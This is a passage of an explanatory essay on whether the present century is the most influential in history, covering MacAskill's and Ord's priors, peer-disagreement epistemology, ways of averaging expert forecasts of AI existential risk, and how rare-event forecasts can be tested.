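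The number of people who will ever live, n, could be enormous. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and a billion people per century would add up to 10¹⁶ people over that time. If humanity also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people around each, the total would be about 10²⁴. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion people ever live, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

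Evidence can overcome a low prior. Bayes' rule gives the amount required:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Moving from a prior of one in a million to even odds takes a Bayes factor of about a million, and moving from 1 in 100 million to just 1 in 10 takes about 10 million. By comparison, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and 100 counts as "decisive" under one textbook convention. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology, which few outsiders have examined closely, could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

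People can have good reason to believe very improbable things. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe our eyes when we see one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is "fishy" in this way, since bad reasoning could readily explain why someone believes it. Current events are easier to notice than those of the distant past or future. People who want governments to take extinction seriously also have a motive to find the present important. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the neighboring states because "this is the one moment in ten thousand ages".

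*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, tries to quantify the evidence that we are. People living at the most influential time would almost certainly see signs of it. But suppose that people in one of the past hundred centuries would also have seen strong signs, and been wrong. MacAskill thought that was a conservative guess, given early Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. The Bayes factor is then at most 1/0.01 = 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

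That figure depends on how narrowly we describe the evidence. If the evidence is just a feeling that the times are momentous, false alarms are common and 100 may be too high. But Li Si's evidence was a group of weak rival states, and no one in the Reformation could point to a technology able to kill everybody. More specific evidence leaves fewer past false alarms to compare it with, which makes a Bayes factor harder to estimate.

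### A short future changes the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version isn't what Parfit meant. It assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. So if we learned that it was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit thought the present was decisive because survival was in doubt.

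Mogensen considers a repair, which is to require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. But then the prior is no longer tiny. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being in the top million is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, and not 1 divided by the average of N. These can be very different. Suppose, counting in centuries, that humanity has an even chance of lasting 10 centuries or a million. The average is about 500,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 500,000 that this century is the most influential. The correct figure is

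½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 5%.

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That alone makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000, which is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

MacAskill's 2019 post used the faulty method. He gave civilization a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated an expected lifespan of at least a million centuries, and set the prior at one in a million. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that the prior is 1/n *if* civilization lasts n centuries, and that he wanted to test the combined claim that this century is the most influential and a vast future lies ahead. He argued that anyone who accepts the time of perils or value lock-in must think this combined claim fairly likely, since they expect it to come true if people act wisely.

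This answers Mogensen on the combined claim, but it limits what the argument can show about risk. In the example with two possible futures, nearly all of the 5% comes from the future in which humanity lasts only ten centuries. The sampling argument does not make that future any less likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% can accept the argument in full, so it cannot show that 20% is too high.

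### Ord's alternative prior

Ord made a different objection in the comments on MacAskill's post. He agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and permanent value lock-in can each happen only once. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10%, in the second 9%, and in the third 8.1%. It is therefore more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one.

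We don't know the real chance per century, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If every possible rate is equally plausible at the start, and the event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a decisive event this century. Ord preferred a variant that gives extra weight to very low and very high rates, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,000. He then argued for counting lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is equivalent to about a twentieth of human history so far. Counted this way, the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% with the variant.

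The choice of prior matters far more than most of the arguments about AI. The table shows how evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 changes the estimates of people who start from different priors.

| Prior | How its author reached it | After the evidence | Bayes factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting lives | 84% | 19 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, counting centuries | 5% | about 2,000 |
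| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill in 2019, counting only the first tenth of civilization's future | 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | MacAskill in 2019, counting all of it | 0.01% | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill in 2020, if 100 trillion people live | 0.0001% | about 100 million |

MacAskill pointed out that these priors are not all for the same claim. Ord estimated the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill asked whether we are at the most influential time or among the most influential people. A lock-in could happen this century without anyone being able to affect it.

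MacAskill also argued that Ord's rule gives absurd answers about other extremes. The first person ever to live would have to see a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. The chances don't add up properly either. If exactly three people ever live, the rule gives a total of

½ + ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = ¾

for the chance that one of them is the most influential, when one of them has to be. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for such cases. He meant it for events like extinction, and for those the missing quarter is simply the chance that the event never happens.

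Two of MacAskill's objections are harder to answer. The result depends on when we start counting, which could be the origin of our species, of mammals or of the information age. The rule also gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the decisive event, which implies that it should have happened long ago. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it ruled the prior out. More cautiously, he argued that the prior should decline over time at some rate, and that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a prior that doesn't. He also found it suspicious that we could infer from guesses about the size of the future population that there was almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century.

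In the 2020 paper, MacAskill called Ord's proposal "a red herring". He accepts that early people may well have more influence, but thinks the reasons for this should count as evidence and not go into the prior. If both of them did the calculation correctly, the result would depend on how strong those reasons are, not on whether they were counted in the prior or as evidence.

### What our early place in history already tells us

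Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that most of the apparent coincidence comes from our being early, which we already know we are. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10²⁴ people ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen one would be among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Anyone who expects such a future has already accepted that coincidence. If the most influential million people are all among those first 100 billion, only a further factor of 100,000 separates this chance from MacAskill's one in a million trillion. For living in the most influential century, rather than being one of the most influential million people, Shlegeris thought the extra factor was only about ten, because roughly a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today.

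We have ordinary reasons to expect people who live early in humanity's history to have unusual influence. For example, a single disaster could wipe out a small population on one planet, but not people spread across distant galaxies. Shlegeris concluded that anyone who finds our position too special to believe should doubt that we really are early. The future might be short, or we might be living in a simulation that later people are running to study their past. Neither possibility means that people who really did live early lacked influence.

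Karnofsky (2021), in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, also argued that technology developed this century could allow people to expand through the galaxy and so determine its future for billions of years. He wrote that he had resisted such arguments for years, mainly because they seemed too "wild", but the alternatives are strange too. Someone who thinks the expansion will take 100,000 years must still believe that we are among the earliest members of a galactic civilization. Someone who thinks it will never happen must believe that humanity will fail to expand despite having perhaps a billion years to do so. Strangeness alone is therefore a poor reason to reject any of these views. But they aren't necessarily equally strange, because the first singles out our century from the thousand in the next 100,000 years.

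The speed of economic growth also sets the present apart. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky observed that the world economy has been growing by a few percent a year for only a few generations, and can't keep doing so for long. At 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore slow down within a tiny fraction of the billion years humanity might last.

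MacAskill considers today's unusually fast growth the strongest argument that this century is the most influential. If new technologies decide the future, the decisive ones are more likely to be invented when technology is advancing quickly. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should therefore see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present period of such growth, which spans about 10,000 years. But spread evenly over the hundred centuries in that period, 10% comes to only 0.1% per century.

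Karnofsky has heard the reply, "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answered by imagining an observer billions of years old, who would see today's rate of growth as having only just begun. That supports the view that we live in a remarkable era, but the case for this century in particular also depends on his view that AI could bring the economy near its physical limits within decades, by making growth accelerate again as growth has several times before.

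MacAskill accepts that living early in history, on a single planet and during rapid growth should enormously raise the probability that this century is the most influential. In 2019 he put that probability at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". Gregory Lewis found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000, a thousand times the threshold for "decisive". If informal considerations about growth and population can justify an update that large, MacAskill needs another reason to say that informal arguments about AI can't justify a further factor of 100. MacAskill replied that he had only meant to give a rough central estimate. Even so, a central estimate of 0.1% makes the claim much less improbable than an estimate of one in a million trillion does.

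### Whether later people will be able to do more

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks people's influence has grown through history, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so if we leave our resources to people in the future, they will probably be able to do more good with them than we can.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money intended to help humanity. That person probably believed that witches could raise storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. They thought slavery was natural and torture was just. They didn't know that asteroids were dangerous, and could have done nothing about them. They would have done better to leave the money to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, when scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear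 winter and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of creating future people. We are surely making comparable mistakes. Someone with a 60% chance of spending money well should pass it to someone with an 80% chance.

The argument doesn't imply that every generation should save forever, because MacAskill expects that learning will eventually slow, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve.

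Mogensen finds it odd to say that earlier people had less influence, since they could affect us but we can't affect them. The claim makes sense only if most of what they could do for us counts as investment, and MacAskill doesn't say clearly what counts. Recruiting altruists is investment, but he lists shaping a society's lasting values as direct spending through which people in 1600 may have had influence. If investment means giving up a benefit now for one in the distant future, then almost everything people do to reduce existential risk is investment, and there is no longer a choice between spending and investing.

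It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. MacAskill says we should judge expected good by our own probabilities, yet he treats the ignorance of people in 1600 as a reason to think they had less influence. Mogensen suggests reconciling these by working out what a person in 1600 would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good by their own judgment, then using our beliefs to estimate how much good that choice would have done.

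Even with clear definitions, the trend may not be a reason to wait. Suppose a sum spent directly would have done 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and the same sum invested on each date would also have done 1, 10 and 100. Direct spending has become far more valuable, but there was never a reason to prefer investing. MacAskill looks only at how the value of direct spending has grown, but the decision depends on how it compares with the value of investing.

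Carl Shulman, another researcher on existential risk, disputed the history in a comment on the 2019 post. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing discussed machines as intelligent as people, and scientists worried about germ warfare in the early 20th century. Anyone looking for extinction risks then could have found both and started work on them. Shulman also stressed diminishing returns. Starting a field does more good per person than making an established one 1% larger, and eradicating smallpox did far more good per dollar than the remaining health projects would. In a future where everyone had good values and knew how to act on them, extra money from an altruist would add very little. Knowledge therefore increases influence over time, while competition from other well-informed people reduces it, and MacAskill's examples mostly illustrate the first effect.

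MacAskill's argument also assumes that our successors will want what we ought to want. A Victorian who cared only about Victorian values would have been unwise to leave money to people today, even though we know much more. MacAskill thinks moral views improve over time, so he trusts later generations. Someone who doubts this improvement, or who expects AI systems with alien goals to be in charge, has less reason to leave resources for the future.

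### What MacAskill has said since

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind about much of this. He told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing two ways of making predictions. One was to expect long-run trends to continue, as he had when he doubted the hypothesis, and the other was to work out in detail what was driving events. He thought the detailed approach had repeatedly been more accurate, on the spread of COVID-19, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He wished he had kept a more formal record, and noted that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

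He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better. AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, which made it plausible that they would soon speed up their own development. Investment in AI was also growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For that reason, he said, "the next five or 10 years really are a special time".

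This fills part of the gap in the argument from growth, which narrowed the period down to thousands of years but not to a particular century. MacAskill would need a Bayes factor of 99 to go from his old estimate of 1% to even odds, or 999 to get there from 0.1%. The four successes he listed aren't strong enough evidence by themselves. They were other people's predictions, which he picked from memory, and they show who is good at forecasting the next few years, while the hypothesis is about how this century compares with all later ones. The evidence that AI could automate research is more directly relevant.

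*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in under a decade. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day, but institutions would not speed up to match. The challenges the paper lists include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings who might deserve moral consideration. Several of these could have permanent effects without killing anyone.

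MacAskill and Moorhouse apply his earlier argument about growing knowledge to AI. If AI will soon be much wiser than people, they think it is best to leave many difficult problems for it to solve. But people may have to make some decisions before they have trustworthy AI to advise them. The relevant wait would then be a few years, rather than the two centuries of compound interest in MacAskill's earlier example.

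He has not fully adopted Parfit's view. Forethought, the research group where he works, lists a January 2026 paper he wrote with Mia Taylor, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. As the title indicates, they don't assume that people can do more good if advanced AI arrives soon. An early arrival may raise the stakes but leave less time to affect the outcome.

### AI compared with agriculture and the rise of humans

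The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters how AI would rank among the technologies of history by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by Nate Silver. Credit cards, at level 7, are a technology of the decade. In April and May 2026 the average probabilities for the top three levels were:

| AI's impact by 2040 is comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
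| Level 8, a technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, a technology of the epoch, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture within 14 years. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average expected level had since risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

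These forecasts make it harder to dismiss a historic transition as a belief held only by people who worry about AI risk. They are also evidence against assuming that the trends of recent decades will continue. But they measure how eventful the period will be, not how influential its people are. Agriculture transformed human life, yet no early farmer could have foreseen or steered the results. The scale compares AI with past technologies, whereas the hinge of history hypothesis also compares this century with every later one. Each of the next million millennia could have its own technology of the millennium. A high rank could also reflect great benefits as easily as great danger, so an 11% chance of level 10 is not an 11% chance of catastrophe.

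### Four cruxes, and which of them evidence can settle

The definition of influence is the least empirical of the four. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether this century is the most influential, if one means that the outcome depends on what happens now and the other means that a dollar does more good now than it ever will again. Only the facts behind the first meaning matter for estimating existential risk, while the second meaning matters for deciding whether to save or spend.

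Choosing a prior is mostly a philosophical matter too, though history offers some evidence. In the discussion of the 2019 post, one commenter pointed out that under a prior like MacAskill's, a trip to the Moon within humanity's first million years would have seemed almost impossible. Another replied that Ord's kind of prior would have predicted such events much earlier than they happened. A person unsure which to use can mix them. Giving a tenth of the weight to Ord's 5% produces a prior of at least 0.5%, however small the other number is. MacAskill suggested, reasonably, that 2,000 centuries without a decisive event should reduce the weight on Ord's prior, but that weight would have to fall very far before the mixture became astronomically small. A third commenter assumed a vast future, combined several simple patterns for how influence might vary over time, and estimated about a 2% chance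 that the most influential moment falls within the next ten centuries.

The strength of the evidence is an empirical question, and it is the one on which MacAskill's view has changed most. It depends on whether AI can automate AI research, whether an AI's goals would be hard to correct, and whether anyone could lock in a set of values, all of which researchers can study now. It also depends on how often people in the past had equally good reasons to think their own time was decisive. MacAskill guessed one century in a hundred, and historians could improve on that estimate.

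How long this high influence will last is also an empirical question, but part of the answer lies far in the future. MacAskill considers a narrower version of the hypothesis that compares us only with people in the next thousand years, since we may not be able to pass resources on any further than that. He finds this version much more plausible before considering the evidence, but harder to support with evidence, because most of what makes the present unusual will still be true in 2300. People may stay on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilization spread across the solar system could exchange messages within hours. If so, later generations will have the same opportunities and more knowledge. But if AI lets someone permanently set the course of the future within a few decades, there will be no later opportunity to save for. The first test is whether technological progress speeds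 up sharply once AI does most of the research. If it doesn't, the case for singling out this century becomes much weaker, even if the risk stays high.

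## Deferring, averaging or keeping one's own estimate

A person who estimates a 10% risk of existential catastrophe will soon meet another who is equally well informed but estimates 0.1%. They cannot settle the disagreement by waiting to see what happens. Philosophers have long debated how such a disagreement should, by itself, affect each person's confidence, usually using much simpler examples.

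Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races. One thinks Horse A won and the other thinks Horse B did. Elga thinks each friend should consider both verdicts equally likely to be correct. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict every time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any of the results. Elga considers that absurd, so the extra confidence can't have been reasonable.

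The equal weight view applies to epistemic peers. In Elga's sense, someone is your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed about it.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a restaurant bill. Five people agree to split it equally. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but a friend with an equally good record gets $45. You should now consider the two answers about equally likely. But if your friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, you could ignore that answer, because comparing a share with the total is a far more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently didn't do it.

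Christensen's rule is that a reason for discounting someone's view has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Learning that an expert had misread the question, or had spent five minutes on it, would qualify. Arguments such as "The answer is $43, so my friend must have made a mistake" or "She puts the risk at 0.1%, so she can't have understood how hard alignment is" don't qualify, because they rely on the disputed reasoning.

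### Disagreements that go deep

Clever, well-informed people disagree about nearly every important question in politics and philosophy, so the equal weight view seems to require giving up almost every interesting opinion. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from a dying infant, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question, and Ann can keep her opinion.

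Elga argues that if Ann also set aside the whole cluster of related questions, she would have too little of her outlook left to hold any definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment.

Disagreements about AI risk often look more like Ann and Beth's than like the restaurant bill, because the two sides also differ about related questions, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments. On Elga's view, people on each side may therefore be able to keep their estimates. But that gives a newcomer no reason to prefer either side, and one who has not yet taken a position on the related questions may have to treat both as peers. Elga accepts that his view demands much more deference than most people show. Christensen, who is stricter still, thinks philosophers who disagree are fairly often peers and should hold their views with less confidence than they do.

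### Evidence that justifies holding firm

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence on which people disagree. Suppose two people study the same material, which in fact makes a hypothesis unlikely. One correctly gives it 20%, while the other misjudges the material and gives it 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who reasoned well should move as far as the person who reasoned badly.

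Averaging can also leave two people with an estimate that the evidence doesn't support. If the evidence supports 30%, and they have carelessly arrived at 70% and 90%, splitting the difference takes them to 80%. Under the equal weight view, 80% is then reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a high number before they met.

Kelly thinks people should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. In his best example, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture, but colleague after colleague independently checks the proof and wrongly declares it unsound. The mathematician should still lose some confidence. After hearing from only one colleague, the mathematician needn't move halfway to that colleague's view, because a genuine proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have.

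A person who has misread the evidence can feel as sure as one who has read it correctly. Christensen imagines an ordinary diner whose answer differs from the one shared by 17 arithmetic whizzes. The diner would be foolish to stay confident, even if the diner was right. Kelly agrees that enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence, so the two views differ most when few people disagree and the evidence is strong. With existential risk, many people disagree and the arguments are far from conclusive, so someone who sides with Kelly should still move their estimate a good deal toward those of others, unless those people have been copying one another.

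Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that people who hold the equal weight view have some peers who reject it, so by its own standard they should be less confident in it. Christensen accepted the point in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said he was less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists shared it, and joked that he was probably still more confident than the view allowed. This is a problem for the view, but it doesn't show that one's own estimate of extinction risk deserves extra weight.

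### Modesty as a working rule

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends an especially strong form of deference. He thinks your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are peers and have shared all their reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of such trees would make smaller errors than by siding with either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam knows his own reasons and the outsider doesn't, but those reasons have already gone into his 80%, and using them again would count them twice.

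Lewis recommends finding the people best placed to answer a question, adopting their answer if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. Someone who thinks the experts are biased has to explain why their own judgment would be better, since an amateur may have the same bias and less knowledge.

Lewis admits that it can be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. For AI risk, the candidates include machine learning researchers, safety researchers, economists and superforecasters. A modest person hopes to avoid relying on their own judgment about AI, but needs some of it to choose among these groups.

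Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects routine deference. He thinks people should judge their own reliability using everything they know about themselves, including what they have studied and how their past judgments turned out. In his view, people who follow modesty ignore most of this, because they describe themselves only as, say, "someone who thinks they reason well" and assume they are as reliable as the average person who fits that description. By the same rule, he argues, you should now think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep, because dreamers usually think they are awake too.

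He does defer to particular people. He once planned a scripted lesson on sunk costs. His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons but still told him to improvise a lesson with volunteers and see what happened. He spent two months on the script anyway, and the lesson failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her, especially once she has heard him out.

One objection to trusting your own judgment is that any crank could claim the same right. Yudkowsky replies that no rule of reasoning can stop people from misusing it, and that he would take modesty more seriously if modest people outperformed everyone else. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for modesty, because a combined forecast is usually more accurate than nearly all of its contributors. But tournaments have also found individuals who beat the average participant year after year, and such people would be wrong to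 treat everyone as a peer. Both findings come from questions whose answers eventually became known. Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction, so Yudkowsky's way of learning whom to trust is of limited help here.

### Why "average the experts" is not one instruction

People who decide to give weight to others still need a way to do it. Take 0.12% and 20%, the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project. The arithmetic mean is

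(0.12% + 20%)/2 = 10.06%.

Another way to average the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the two forecasts become 0.0012 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%. The two methods of averaging therefore give answers that differ by a factor of six.

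The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one group is right but can't tell which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.06%, by the law of total probability. The exact value of a very low estimate hardly affects the mean. If the skeptics had said 0.0001%, the mean would still be about 10%.

The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both groups are making noisy estimates of the same thing, each as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Low estimates have a large effect on the result. If the skeptics had said 0.0001%, it would be 0.05%, and a single forecast of 0% would make it zero.

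The geometric mean also has the advantage of giving the same result whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which multiplies everyone's odds by ten. The geometric mean becomes 14.8% in either order, whereas the arithmetic mean becomes 53% if people average first and 36% if they average afterward. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should not have stayed equal. The concerned group thought such evidence more likely, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 73%, and then averaging afterward also gives 53%.

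Equal weights are themselves a choice. The 2023 project happened to have eleven people on each side, but a different guest list would have produced a different average:

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 7.9% |

For questions whose outcomes become known, the evidence tends to favor combining forecasts as odds. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested an odds-based formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used methods. The formula also extremized the combined forecast, moving it further from 50%.

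Extremizing works when people hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, see separate evidence, and each move to 70%. Their combined evidence supports about 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. If they had both seen the same evidence, the combined estimate would still be 70%. Extremizing seems to help superforecasters less, perhaps because they have already shared what they know.

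These results may not carry over to extinction. Extremizing lowers any estimate that is already below 50%, but that can be the wrong direction. Suppose two people start from a 1% risk and separate evidence takes each of them to 5%. Combining their evidence gives a risk of about 22%. Squaring the odds of their 5% estimate, a strong form of extremizing, would give about 0.3%. People don't agree on a starting point for extinction risk, so they can't tell which way to adjust.

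The reasons for the disagreement also matter. When a thousand people guess about an election, the differences between their guesses can be well described as noise. The skeptics and the concerned group had two fairly coherent views of how the world works, which led them to different answers. That is closer to the situation the arithmetic mean describes, but only for someone who would give each view an equal chance of being right.

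### Why a headcount overstates the evidence

All these methods treat each forecast as a separate piece of information. Kelly argues that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that nearly all the people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He did not believe this was an accident. The students had found their own teachers' reasons especially persuasive. If they believed something because their teacher did, counting them added nothing to counting the teacher.

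Statistics gives a rough idea of how little. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is only as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.2, a hundred forecasters are worth 4.8 independent forecasters, and no number of them is worth more than five. The people need never have met. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are bound to react to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence and not two.

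People who estimate AI risk often read the same few books and reports, work in the same organizations and know one another's estimates. Superforecasters share habits and training. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their estimates independently.

Averaging experts' estimates within a field can't remove the bias that comes from who chooses to enter it. For example, 1,000 people might read the case for AI risk and 100 of them find it convincing. If 50 of those 100 go to work on the problem, along with 18 of the other 900, about 74% of the field's 68 experts will find the argument convincing, although only 10% of its readers did. Lewis raises a similar worry about philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, while most philosophers don't.

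The experts can answer that a good argument would produce the same pattern, since people who correctly see a danger are more likely to work on it. They also know the technical details and have thought about objections that newcomers raise. Both points are fair, but they show only that the experts' agreement is weak evidence of either bias or danger. A better test would be whether people change their estimates after studying the subject for reasons other than concern about the danger. The skeptics of 2023 come close to such a group, and they barely changed their estimates, but FRI chose them for their skepticism, so they were not a neutral sample either.

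Critics say that superforecasters know too little about AI and learned their skills on questions that resolve within a year or two. Forecasters usually do well on such questions by expecting little change. That habit could fail badly on a question about an unprecedented change over 75 years, and a tournament of short-term questions would never reveal the problem.

Superforecasters can reply that they are used to learning unfamiliar subjects quickly, and that their careers and friendships depend less on the answer. They can also point out that the specialists have no track record on long-range questions either. The tournament's results so far do not show which group to trust about extinction. A newcomer therefore has reason to give both groups substantial weight, and no good reason to base those weights on the groups' sizes.

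### Publishing two numbers

Lewis recognizes that a community would stop learning if everyone in it deferred to the experts. Someone has to examine the arguments, build models and occasionally discover that the experts are wrong. Christensen adds that inquiry may go best when different people defend rival answers with more confidence than the evidence justifies, though he doesn't think this makes their confidence rational.

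A person can avoid this conflict by keeping two numbers: an independent impression to guide research and an all-things-considered estimate to guide decisions. For example, a researcher may think the experts have made a mistake, spend years trying to show it, and still accept that the experts are probably right.

Publishing both also prevents double counting, which can badly distort an average. Suppose Ana has studied a risk for years and puts it at 30%. Ben, Chloe and Dev have each thought about it a little, and on their own would say 2%, 3% and 5%. All three decide that Ana knows best and tell people 30%:

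| | Independent impression | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 2% | 30% |
| Chloe | 3% | 30% |
| Dev | 5% | 30% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 30% |

Every method of averaging the published estimates gives 30%, and what Ben, Chloe and Dev thought on their own is lost. The problem gets worse if Ana treats her colleagues' agreement as confirmation and raises her estimate to 40%, because they may then follow her again.

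Ben, Chloe and Dev may have been right to defer, because Ana might know much more than they do. If she does, 30% is a better guide to action than 10%. But a newcomer should be able to decide how much weight to give her. If Ben writes "2% on my own reading of the arguments, 30% after taking account of Ana", the newcomer can see where the 30% came from and make that decision. Lewis therefore thinks the independent impression is usually the more useful number to publish.

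The label does not make an impression fully independent. Ben may have learned most of the arguments from Ana and never heard the best replies. It helps to write down a number before any discussion, as the tournament's participants did in 2022. It also helps to name the two or three sources that most influenced the number, because a reader can then notice when ten impressions all come from the same book.

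## How far estimates of untestable events can be checked

Labels show where an estimate came from, but not whether it is any good. The usual test is to compare someone's forecasts with what happened. Testing very small probabilities this way takes a great many forecasts.

### Small probabilities and quiet years

Suppose two people forecast the same independent rare events. One always says 0.1% and the other always says 1%. Each time nothing happens, the result favors the first person by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. These ratios multiply, so the number of quiet questions it takes to favor the first person by 20 to 1 is

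n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331.

Suppose one person gives each of many independent events a 0.1% chance, and a second person gives each a 1% chance. If about 330 of these events were checked and none had happened, the evidence would favor the first person by 20 to 1. An observer who began undecided would then be about 95% sure that the first person was right. A single event that did happen would favor the second person by 10 to 1, canceling the evidence from about 254 events that did not happen. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,300 questions. The whole 2022 tournament had 172, including some on prices and test scores.

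Waiting for the catastrophe itself is even less informative. Someone who puts the risk at 20% by 2100, and spreads it evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026, expects a yearly risk of 1 − 0.8^(1/74), or 0.30%. The chance of ten quiet years is then

0.8^(10/74) = 0.970.

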